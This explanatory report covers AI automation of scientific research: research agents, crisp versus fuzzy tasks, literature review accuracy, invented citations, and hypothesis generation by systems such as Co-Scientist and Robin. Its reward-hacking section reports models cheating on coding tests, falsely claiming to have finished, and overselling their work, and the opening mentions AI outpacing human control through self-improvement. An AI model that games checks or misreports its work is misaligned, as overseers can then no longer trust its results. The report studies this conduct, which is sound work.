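# Automating scientific research with AI: the safety risks, and which tasks are automated first

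## What does it mean to automate scientific research?

Automating scientific research means using machines to do work that scientists would otherwise do. Computers have run instruments and done calculations for decades. AI systems now also read papers, suggest hypotheses, write and run the code for experiments, prove theorems and draft manuscripts.

The first research tasks that AI systems take over are mostly ones like writing a program or proving a theorem, because a computer can check the results quickly and cheaply. Work that depends on a laboratory, or on judgements about which experts disagree, is automated more slowly.

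Automating research could fill the literature with unsound findings, mislead developers into thinking an unsafe AI system is safe, and make it easier to cause harm, deliberately or by accident. It could also push AI development beyond human control, above all through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. Much of the danger arises because AI can produce results faster than people can check them.

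### The tasks of a study

Suppose a plant biologist suspects that tomato seedlings raised on slightly salty water are better at surviving a later drought. She starts by *reading the literature* to find out what others have measured and whether somebody has already answered the question. Then she *forms a hypothesis* that mild salt stress makes the plants close their leaf pores sooner, so they lose less water when the soil dries out. She *designs an experiment* with 200 seedlings, half on salty water and half on plain, and places them on the bench at random so that neither group gets better light. *Running the experiment* takes two months of watering the seedlings, then withholding water, then counting the survivors. When she *analyses the data*, she finds that 71 of the 100 salted seedlings survived, compared with 54 of the 100 others. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only one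 or two experiments out of a hundred.

*Judging the result* is a different job from analysing it. The biologist has to decide how much her numbers support, and whether they would hold in a farmer's field. The salted plants may have needed less water simply because they grew smaller, in which case the hypothesis about leaf pores is wrong even though the prediction came true. After that she *writes up* the study and *chooses the next question*. She might measure the pores directly, try another variety, or drop the subject. Researchers call the ability to choose questions well "research taste".

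Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, divide the same work into four stages instead, while Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, add the review of finished manuscripts. In real studies, researchers also go back to earlier stages. For example, the biologist returns to her design after a failed trial run and to the literature after an odd result.

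### Tools, agents and end-to-end automation

A program that counts wilted leaves in photographs would automate one small piece of the tomato study. It is a tool because the biologist decides when to use it and what the counts mean. She could hand over more by asking an AI system to find every earlier experiment on salt and drought, extract the survival rates, and compare them with her own. The system would have to pick search terms, open papers, write code, and repair the code when it fails, without an instruction for each step. Such a system is a research agent working under her direction. In end-to-end automation, one system does the whole study, from choosing the question to writing the paper, as the system in *The AI Scientist* (2024) does for small studies in machine learning.

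Wei and colleagues arrange these possibilities as levels. At the first level, the AI is a "computational oracle" that answers a problem a human has posed. At the second, it is an assistant that carries out set stages of a study and then returns control to the human, who still supplies the hypothesis. At the third, it runs the full research cycle by itself, while people set broad directions and check the results. The survey also sketches a fourth level, not yet reached when it appeared in 2025, at which AI would invent new instruments and theoretical frameworks.

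Actual products do not fit neatly into these categories. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) treats assistants and agents as points on a continuum of autonomy and puts systems that combine AI with laboratory robots in a separate category. Ding and colleagues say agency begins when the system, rather than a human, selects the next action within at least one stage of research.

A level of autonomy describes who makes the decisions, not whether they are good. Ding and colleagues point out that a system can go from idea to finished manuscript without discovering anything, because its claim may rest on a weak comparison, an invented citation, or one lucky result picked from many attempts.

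### How a language model becomes a research agent

Most current research agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. By itself, the model can only produce text, so it cannot open a file or run an experiment.

*Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes how developers connect a model to sources it can search, to tools, and to a memory that keeps information from earlier steps. The developer gives the model a written description of each tool, such as a program that runs code. When the model's output contains a request in the right format, ordinary software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, carries out the request and pastes the result into the model's next input.

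Then the process repeats. Suppose the biologist gives an agent her data file and asks whether salt raised survival. The model requests the first rows of the file, and the scaffolding returns them. The model then writes a short analysis program, but when the scaffolding runs it, it returns an error message because one column mixes numbers with words. The model rewrites the program, gets a result, and drafts a conclusion. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished or when it reaches a limit on the number of steps. Anthropic uses the word "agent" only for systems in which the model directs this process itself. It uses "workflow" for systems in which a programmer has fixed the sequence of steps in advance.

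More elaborate versions run several copies of a model at once. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an agent can split a goal into parts and give them to subagents that work in parallel. Scientists can also write "skills", often plain text files, that describe how their laboratory does a particular job. These files supply some of the craft knowledge that papers leave out.

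Mistakes accumulate over long runs. If each step goes right 99% of the time and nothing catches the mistakes, a run of 100 steps finishes without an error only about 37% of the time. An agent that reads error messages and repairs its own work does much better, so success on long runs depends heavily on whether the environment returns an informative signal when something goes wrong.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and verification

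The agent gets an error message when its program breaks, but no comparable signal when it misreads what the tomato result means. The alignment researcher Jan Leike wrote about this difference in a November 2024 essay on "crisp and fuzzy tasks" on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute have since built on his essay in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026).

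A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's findings imply, lacks such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree. Tasks fall on a spectrum between the two, and work that looks crisp often involves fuzzy decisions. In her survival count, for example, the biologist has to decide whether to include a seedling that died before the drought began.

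People can judge some fuzzy tasks well. They can tell whether a picture contains a bus, for example, even though hardly anyone can write down exact rules for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues use the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for those on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so that approval does not show correctness. Their example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that 19th-century physicists believed light waves must travel through. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. An AI system trained on the approval of physicists in 1880 would have learned to endorse the aether.

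Verification means checking that a result is correct, and some results take far more time and effort to check than others. If a mathematician or an AI system writes a proof in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, a computer can check every step. Automated tests can show that a program works on the cases they cover. Testing the tomato hypothesis takes another two months in the greenhouse, and a human reader must weigh the biologist's conclusions. Google DeepMind describes a bottleneck in which agents have made ideas abundant and easy to produce, while testing most of them remains slow and expensive. Automated laboratories help in some fields, but experiments with cells still take time because the cells have to grow.

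### Reward hacking

Developers train models partly by scoring their outputs and strengthening whatever behaviour scored well. When the checks are weak, this can lead to reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of King Midas, who got the golden touch he asked for and found his food turning to metal, and a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the marks.

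In research, the measure might be a statistically significant result. Suppose salt has no effect on tomatoes, and an agent runs twenty independent comparisons (by leaf size, by tray, by week and so on), each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the agent reports that comparison without mentioning the other nineteen, it meets the target but misleads the biologist.

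Recent models do behave in ways like this. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. Because these tasks could not be completed honestly, the rates should not be applied to ordinary work. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that in ordinary work AI systems often oversell what they have done and play down problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks whose results a program cannot easily check. The essay is one experienced user's account and doesn't measure how often this happens, but it fits what one would expect if models cheat where checking is weakest.

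### Alignment research and capabilities research

Researchers distinguish two aims in research on AI itself. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more. For example, an engineer changes how a model learns, measures its score on a set of programming problems, keeps the change if the score rises, and tries again. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. A typical study might test whether a model that answers honestly in tests stays honest when lying would benefit it and nobody seems to be watching.

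Bowkis and colleagues argue that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research than in capabilities research. Engineers can measure a model's programming skill directly, but alignment researchers cannot safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. They must rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals read from inside the model, and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about what the powerful model would do in that position. Plenty of alignment work is still crisp, including writing the code for these experiments. But if the argument is right, a research agent may speed up capabilities research more than it speeds up alignment research.

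### From DENDRAL to language-model agents

People have been trying to automate scientific reasoning for about sixty years. At Stanford from 1965, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the chemist Carl Djerassi developed DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules from the fragments they left in a mass spectrometer. It searched a tree of possible arrangements of atoms and discarded those that broke the rules of chemistry. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, describe it as the first expert system (a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists) for forming scientific hypotheses. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Computers, Artificial Intelligence, and Expert Systems in Biomedical Research*, it worked faster than an expert and about as accurately, but after more than a decade it could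 still handle only certain families of compounds. Unlike DENDRAL, Adam, a "robot scientist" that its builders commissioned in 2005, ran experiments. It generated hypotheses about which yeast genes encode particular enzymes, grew the yeast with robotic equipment, and analysed the growth curves. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, report that Adam tested 20 hypotheses and confirmed 12 with high confidence. It reached a wrong conclusion about one gene. The experiment had come out as predicted, but the gene had another known function that could explain the result, and Adam's model of yeast could not represent that function.

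The next great success was AlphaFold2, a tool Google DeepMind presented in 2020 that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (2024), which announced a Nobel Prize for the work, AlphaFold2's makers have used it on virtually all of the 200 million known proteins, and more than two million people had used it by October 2024. Language models can do a wider range of tasks than AlphaFold2, which does only one. By 2023 researchers had methods for making a model alternate between reasoning and using tools, and had built agents for research itself. One from that year, Coscientist, designed and ran chemical reactions. More agents followed from 2024. Google's similarly named Co-Scientist generates and ranks hypotheses, and Robin, from the research organisation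 FutureHouse, proposed a new use for an existing drug. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a pipeline that runs from the first idea to peer review. Ding and colleagues see these agents as a break with the older tradition. Adam recorded its hypotheses and their origins in a form that others could audit, and tested them on living yeast, whereas a language-model agent can produce a complete paper with no comparable check unless its builders add one.

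## How well can AI search and review scientific literature?

Before the plant biologist salts any seedlings, she needs to know what others have found. She has to find the relevant papers, then extract data from them, such as how much salt each team used and how many plants survived. She will also have narrower questions, such as whether mild salt closes the leaf pores of tomatoes, and will want answers with citations she can follow. Finally, where the experiments disagree, somebody has to weigh them and write a synthesis.

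AI systems now do most literature searching well, and in one large test they extracted data from papers more accurately than human researchers did. They often answer questions well, but their citations are wrong often enough that a careful reader has to check them. Weighing conflicting evidence still requires an expert.

### How a literature agent works

A literature agent is a research agent whose main tools are databases of papers. Suppose the biologist asks one whether mild salt stress helps tomatoes survive drought. The language model first turns her question into search terms. *Medea* describes an agent for drug discovery that sends such terms to two databases at once, merges the results and removes duplicates. The model then scores each paper for relevance and notes what type of study it is. It reads passages from the highest-scoring papers and drafts an answer with citations. If the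 evidence seems insufficient, a good agent searches again. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports that PaperQA does this. Finally, the agent should compare every sentence of the draft with the source it cites.

Search terms miss papers that use different words for the same thing. A database may hold only the abstract of a paper behind a paywall. The model may rank a decisive paper so low that it never reads it, misread a number, or cite the wrong source for a finding. Agents that propose hypotheses or run whole studies also begin by searching and reviewing the literature, so they are prone to the same errors.

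In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured where the errors arise. They took the three highest-ranked open-source systems on a public leaderboard, which each divide the work among several agents. Searchers summarise web pages, researchers combine the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. An AI judge compared samples of each agent's output with the material the agent had received. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

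Agents that handled one document at a time made mistakes in about 1% to 15% of samples. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the rate rose to 62% when a search agent summarised all the results of a query together, and to 71% for the research agent's notes. These mistakes include missing citations as well as unsupported statements. AI-Q uses a small model for the notes, so a stronger one would probably do better.

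In the finished reports, cited sources supported 59% of the claims that needed a citation for AI-Q, 29% for a system called MS-Agent, and 7% for TrajectoryKit. Most of AI-Q's errors arose in the final assembly, usually because the orchestrator dropped or muddled a citation. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model throughout, repeatedly attached invented statistics to sources that did not contain them. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a standard measure of report quality, so a high score on such a measure is poor evidence that a report is accurate.

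### Finding the papers

LitQA2, a test from FutureHouse, asks narrow biology questions whose answers are in the body of a particular paper but not its abstract. Models can answer few of these questions from memory. In *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), GPT-5.4 without search got 17.6% of 91 questions right when given no answer options. On the original multiple-choice version, *Cross-Disciplinary Knowledge Retrieval and Synthesis* (2025) reports 71.1% for FutureHouse's search agent Crow and 60.5% for PaperQA2, the successor to PaperQA. Multiple choice is easier because models can guess, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

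LitQA2 is part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests. Of the LAB-Bench tasks examined in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), LitQA2 was the only one on which the tested models did not score below human experts, and they needed a search tool to do so. The tool searched a small collection that contained every paper the questions required, which is much easier than searching the whole literature.

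A systematic review needs every relevant study, whereas a LitQA2 question needs only one. Reviewers run a broad search that may return thousands of abstracts, then screen them to decide which papers to keep. A screener's *sensitivity* is the share of relevant papers it keeps, and its *specificity* is the share of irrelevant papers it rejects.

Suppose the biologist's search returns 5,000 abstracts, of which 100 are relevant, and her screener has 96% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

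| | Relevant papers | Irrelevant papers |
|---|---|---|
| Screener keeps | 96 | 98 |
| Screener rejects | 4 | 4,802 |
| Total | 100 | 4,900 |

She now has 194 papers to read instead of 5,000 abstracts. Of the papers, 98 are irrelevant, which she will notice after spending some time on them. She won't find the four relevant papers that are missing unless she goes through the rejected abstracts.

Missing four papers often barely changes the average result. If the 96 studies she has show salt raising survival by 15 percentage points on average, and the missing four all found no effect, the average over all 100 (counting each study equally) is 14.4 points. But if the missing papers are the only four field trials, rejected by the screener because their abstracts discuss irrigation and never mention salt stress, she would conclude that nobody had tested the idea outside a greenhouse. Misses also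 matter more when the literature is small. With only ten relevant papers, a screener that catches each with 96% probability has about a one-in-three chance of missing at least one. And if she only wants to know whether somebody has already done her experiment, missing one paper could lead her to spend two months repeating it.

A real system called otto-SR performs at about this level. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, its developers tested it on 32,357 records from five finished reviews, using the decisions the original reviewers made after reading the full papers as the correct answers. It reached 96.7% sensitivity and 97.9% specificity, while graduate-level human researchers reached 81.7% and 98.1%. At the human researchers' sensitivity, the biologist would lose about 18 of her 100 papers.

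The developers then had otto-SR redo and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous reviews of medical evidence. The search covered 146,276 records. The system wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review, and it found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the additional studies may be newer than the original reviews. Cao, who presented the work at a conference in May 2026, said the run took two days and estimated that the same work would take people about 12 work-years. The team also had people check the discrepancies and verify the data behind the new analyses.

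otto-SR's developers tested their own system, and five reviews are a small sample of the subjects reviewers cover. Other screening tools have done well on one review and badly on another. According to UBC Wiki, otto-SR used GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction. Both models date from the first half of 2025, so a system built on current models may do better. A sensible reviewer would still test any screener on a few hundred abstracts from her own subject before relying on it for the rest.

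### Extracting the data

The otto-SR team also tested data extraction, using 4,495 data points from 495 studies. The system got 93.1% right and the human researchers got 79.7%. Where values were disputed, reviewers decided the correct answer without knowing where each value came from.

Some wrong values distort a review's results far more than others. Papers report both the standard deviation, which describes how much individual plants vary, and the standard error, which describes how precisely the study has measured the average. In a group of 100 plants, the standard deviation is ten times the standard error. If an extractor mistakes the standard error for the standard deviation, the study looks ten times more precise than it is. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, commonly weights each by the inverse square of its standard error, so this study could get a hundred times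 its proper weight. A reviewer can save effort by checking the most influential numbers first.

Extraction is harder when the data lie outside the main text. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a more realistic successor to LAB-Bench from FutureHouse and its commercial spin-off Edison Scientific, tests models on the same figures and tables in three ways. The model gets an image of the figure, the whole paper, or only the question, in which case it must find the paper itself. The models of early 2026 read figures and especially tables well when given the image. Accuracy fell when they had to locate the figure in the paper, and fell again when they had to find the paper too.

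Web search helped models most on questions about the main text of papers, patents and clinical trials. It helped less with supplementary files, which come in many formats, and models did worst on specialised scientific databases, where several entries may have nearly the same name. An agent could therefore probably fill in the biologist's salt concentrations from papers' methods sections, but she should check any survival rates it took from a graph or a spreadsheet.

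### Answering questions with citations

OpenScholar, from the University of Washington and the non-profit institute Ai2, is the best-known system built to answer scientific questions from the literature. It searches 45 million open-access papers and writes an answer from the passages it finds. The University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) reports that 16 scientists preferred its answers to those of subject experts 51% of the time. When the developers combined OpenScholar's search and citation methods with OpenAI's larger GPT-4o model, the figure rose to 70%. With GPT-4o alone it was only 32%, and that model had invented 78–90% of its research citations, so most of the improvement came from connecting it to real papers.

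The scientists may have partly rewarded length. Answers from the two versions of OpenScholar averaged 1,447 and 706 words, compared with 424 for the experts, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. A longer answer can usefully cover more ground, but a fairer test would have given the experts the same space.

General-purpose models with search have since caught up. OpenScholar's lead author ran tests for *Nature* in which GPT-5 with web access scored 55% for correctness on computer science questions, human scientists 54% and OpenScholar 57% (*Nature*, quoted in Human Progress' *OpenAI’s GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*). Ai2 has built OpenScholar's methods into a research assistant called Asta. Its newer DR Tulu model searches in several steps and writes longer reports, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026).

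### Invented and unsupported citations

A citation can fail because the source does not exist or because it does not support the claim. Invented sources are the easier problem to fix. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested web addresses cited by ten systems, most of them from 2025 or earlier. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The researchers then gave three models a small program that checks whether an address works. The share of dead links in the final answers fell from between 5% and 16% to below 1% for all three.

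AI models often cite working, relevant links that don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions that required several sources. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim only 39–77% of the time. More searching made this worse. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that models confuse facts from different sources when they have too many to combine.

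These figures probably overstate how often the claims themselves are false. An AI judge failed a claim if the cited page contradicted it, didn't address it, or gave uncertain evidence. The method also treated a citation at the end of a passage as the source for all the uncited sentences before it. But a reader who relies on the citation can't tell a true claim with a bad source from a false one, so it is still worth opening the source for any claim that matters.

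Some invented references get past authors and reviewers into print. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a *Lancet* audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found that one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references across three computational linguistics conference series in 2024 and 2025, half of them at a single conference in late 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which checked suspected cases by hand, found 3 invented references in one computing education conference's proceedings in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

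Invented references are clearly becoming more common, though they are still rare and counts of them are error-prone. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) first reported that 17% of references in a set of AI survey papers were invented. When its author checked the papers' source files, the rate for 50 surveys was about 0.14%. The first figure was too high because faulty extraction had made real references look fake.

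### Weighing conflicting evidence

Suppose the biologist finds 60 experiments in which salted plants survived drought better and 36 in which they did not. She has to decide which differences between the studies explain the disagreement, and which studies are too weak or too unlike her own case to include. For example, most of the positive studies may have used seedlings in small pots, where the soil dries out within days, while the negative ones used larger plants. A vote count would favour salt but ignore this difference.

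Checklists help AI assess some aspects of a study's quality. The otto-SR system assessed 345 studies for risk of bias, meaning design flaws that could distort the result. Its agreement with the human reference, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.98 on the standard checklist for randomised trials but only 0.74 on the one for studies of diagnostic tests.

A checklist covers only the flaws that its writers foresaw. Laurent and colleagues therefore included a harder task in LABBench2. They took medical questions from 100 published reviews, named a study that the expert panel had left out, and asked the model to explain why. The model gets no list of possible reasons, so it has to notice that, say, the comparison group received a different treatment. This task still has an answer on record, because a panel has already made the decision. No panel has ruled on the biologist's 96 experiments, and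 two good plant scientists might reasonably disagree about the small pots. She can ask an agent to sort the studies by pot size and plant age, which would take her days by hand, and then judge for herself whether the pattern explains the conflict.

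## Can AI propose hypotheses worth testing?

Suppose the biologist finds that pot size does explain the conflict. Salt helps seedlings in small pots and makes no difference to larger plants. She doesn't know why, so she asks an agent for hypotheses, which produces forty in ten minutes. Testing one takes two months in the greenhouse, so testing them all one at a time would take nearly seven years.

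AI systems have proposed hypotheses that held up in experiments on human cells, and one hypothesis that matched a discovery a laboratory had not yet published. But people chose the questions, and in several drug studies experts also picked which proposals to test. Plausible ideas are now easy to produce, but neither scientists nor models can reliably tell from a written proposal which ones will work.

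### Novel, plausible and true

Anyone can score a search agent on questions about what a paper found, because the answers are on record. A proposed hypothesis has no recorded answer, and it can be new, plausible or true without being all three. The idea that salted plants survive drought because they are smaller and use less water is plausible and may be true, but it isn't new. The idea that salt kills a root fungus that weakens plants in a drought might be new and plausible but still false. The idea that salted leaves survive by reflecting more moonlight is new, but too implausible to justify two months of work.

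A biologist can check whether an AI's hypothesis is new by searching the literature. Yet only 38% of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined came with any description of how their developers checked novelty. Plausibility depends on expert judgment, and experts disagree. Only an experiment can show whether the hypothesis is true.

### Ideas from language models and from experts

The first large comparison of human and AI research ideas measured only reviewers' opinions. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Each proposed a new way of prompting a language model, which means wording its instructions so that it performs better. Prompting research is cheap, which mattered because the team planned to have people carry out the ideas later. For every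 human proposal, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one on the same topic. Another model then rewrote all the proposals in one style so that reviewers could not recognise the AI's by their prose.

The 79 reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from the AI, gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84. The AI's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility and slightly higher overall, but chance could explain both differences. When one of the researchers chose the best AI ideas by hand, the average overall score rose from 4.85 to 5.34, so the AI was ranking its own ideas poorly.

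The comparison was a little unfair to the humans. The agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic and submitted the ones it ranked highest, whereas 37 of the 49 experts thought of their idea on the spot. On average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas, so it was fairly ordinary. But only about 200 of the agent's 4,000 ideas remained after the team removed near-duplicates.

Reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two groups and used one group's scores to predict whether the other would place the idea near the top or the bottom. These predictions were right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 72% for finished papers on language models at a major AI conference. The best AI judge matched the human reviewers 53% of the time.

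### What happened when researchers carried the ideas out

The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. Of these researchers, 24 received an idea from the AI and 19 received one from an expert, and they did not know which. They could adjust details such as the choice of dataset but had to keep the proposed method. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the results blind.

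| Average score out of 10 | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI's ideas, before | AI's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures, by margins too large to put down to chance. This is good evidence that the AI's early lead was an illusion. The AI's ideas also ended up below the experts' on all four measures, but with only 43 projects the difference could easily be luck, so the study is weak evidence that the AI's ideas were worse.

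Reviewers of the original proposals had mostly assumed that the methods would work. Once they had results, they noticed small improvements, missing comparisons with earlier methods and high computing costs. The AI had also proposed some studies that were too expensive, such as ones that required recruiting native speakers to judge a model's output. In six projects the researchers replaced human judges with automatic scoring, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

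Selection probably contributed too. From thousands of proposals, the agent had picked those that a model rated most similar to accepted papers. Selecting so heavily on how a proposal reads tends to favour ideas that merely sound good. Consistent with this, Si and colleagues found that scores before execution were mostly weak predictors of scores afterwards, and that the AI ideas reviewers found most exciting tended to be less exciting once someone had tried them.

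Both studies used a model from mid-2024 and covered one narrow kind of AI research. Current models are far more capable and may well have better ideas. But it is hard to judge an idea before anyone has tried it, and I expect that problem to last longer because it depends less on the model.

### How Co-Scientist generates and ranks hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist subjects the model's output to repeated criticism. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of agents that all run on Google's Gemini 2.0, each with its own instructions. A scientist enters a research goal and any constraints, and a supervisor agent assigns the work.

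1. A generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists.
2. A reflection agent reviews each draft as a journal's referee would, looking for errors and for earlier papers with the same idea. Access to search matters here, because it helped to stop the system from inventing hypotheses that seemed new but made no sense.
3. A ranking agent pits hypotheses against each other in pairs, while another agent groups similar ones and removes duplicates.
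4. An evolution agent rewrites the leaders by combining them, simplifying them or borrowing an analogy from another field.
5. A meta-review agent collects the criticisms that keep recurring and passes them to the other agents for the next round.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, as chess does. In the standard version, if two hypotheses have ratings *a* and *b*, the first should win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)), so a hypothesis with a 200-point lead should win about 76% of the time. After each match, points move from the loser to the winner, and more points move if the win was unexpected.

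A language model decides which hypothesis wins each match, so a high rating shows that the model prefers a hypothesis, not that the hypothesis is true. Across 203 research goals, ratings rose on average the longer the system ran, but the developers acknowledge that the ratings are not based on an independent standard of correctness. They also asked biomedical experts to rank the output of four AI systems on 11 problems. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, only slightly better than the 2.5 every system would have averaged if the experts had no preference.

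### Testing Co-Scientist's proposals

Laboratory tests are better evidence. The final version of *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2026), published in *Nature* in May, reports the results. In the first test, Co-Scientist searched 2,300 approved drugs for ones that might treat cancers other than those they were approved for. Oncologists read its top 30 suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer, and chose five. Three of the five stopped leukaemia cells from growing in a dish.

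These ideas were not new. Researchers had given binimetinib, a melanoma drug and the most potent of the three, to leukaemia patients who had already had many treatments, and it did little for them. Co-Scientist suggested trying it on newly diagnosed patients. Three hits out of five is also hard to interpret without knowing how many randomly chosen cancer drugs would have done the same.

The team then asked for drugs that nobody had tried against this leukaemia, even in a dish. Experts again picked three to test, and one, KIRA6, worked. It halved the viability of one line of leukaemia cells at 10 nanomolar, whereas the same effect took 180 nanomolar in non-cancerous cells. But it took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar in two of the other three leukaemia lines, so a dose high enough to kill those cells would harm healthy ones first. Other researchers had already explored KIRA6's target in this cancer,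 a fact included in Co-Scientist's output, but they had not used this drug.

Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. In one leukaemia cell line, five of them had a greater effect than the drugs' separate effects would predict. Three did so in a second line, and two did so in both. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes only that the system, under expert guidance, generated candidates that experiments in cells then supported. Many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients.

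The second test concerned liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Co-Scientist proposed targets among the proteins that switch genes on and off, and experts chose its top three for testing. Drugs against two of them reduced scarring in small clusters of human liver cells. According to Google DeepMind, Gary Peltz, the Stanford researcher who ran the study, also picked two drugs, and neither helped. The result is encouraging, but only five drugs were tested, and two successes placed at random among them would both fall in Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025) reports a critic's objection that scientists had already studied these drugs for liver fibrosis.

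The third test checked Co-Scientist against a result that researchers had already found but not published. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread between species of bacteria. The DNA travels in a protein shell, and the team had found that the shell picks up tails from different viruses. The tail determines which bacteria the DNA can enter. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the team gave Co-Scientist the research question, an introduction and a list of references. Two days later it returned five hypotheses and ranked the team's answer first. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, add that some of the other four have led to new work in their laboratories.

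Google has since tested the system's proposals more directly. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., August 2026) reports that Co-Scientist designed a safer recipe for making MXenes, a family of very thin, layered materials. A partly automated reactor followed the recipe and produced a layered material that resembled an MXene in key respects.

### Robin and a disease of the retina

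Unlike the original Co-Scientist, FutureHouse's Robin also analyses the results of an experiment and uses them to choose the next one. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* describes it as combining two literature agents, Crow and Falcon, with a data analysis agent, Finch. People chose the disease and did the laboratory work.

The disease was dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. According to *Musing 120*, Robin read 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that a treatment might target. Its top-ranked idea was to help cells at the back of the eye engulf debris, a process called phagocytosis. It then reviewed about 400 more papers and suggested 30 existing drugs to test.

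One drug that increased phagocytosis in the first round, Y-27632, blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin proposed measuring which genes the drug affects, and Finch found that the drug raised the activity of a gene that helps cells pump out fats. Robin then suggested a second set of drugs, including another ROCK inhibitor, ripasudil. Ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5 times, according to BGR's *This AI System Found A Potential Cure For Blindness*. Human analysts who worked from the same raw data confirmed Finch's conclusions, Clinical Laboratory International reports.

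Parts of this idea had already been published. Doctors in Japan use ripasudil for glaucoma, and a 2021 review, *Neovascular Macular Degeneration*, had discussed the drug in connection with wet macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. The wet and dry forms differ, as a member of the Robin team explained in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, so evidence about the drug in one form does not settle whether it works in the other. Still, an eye specialist could have made the same connection.

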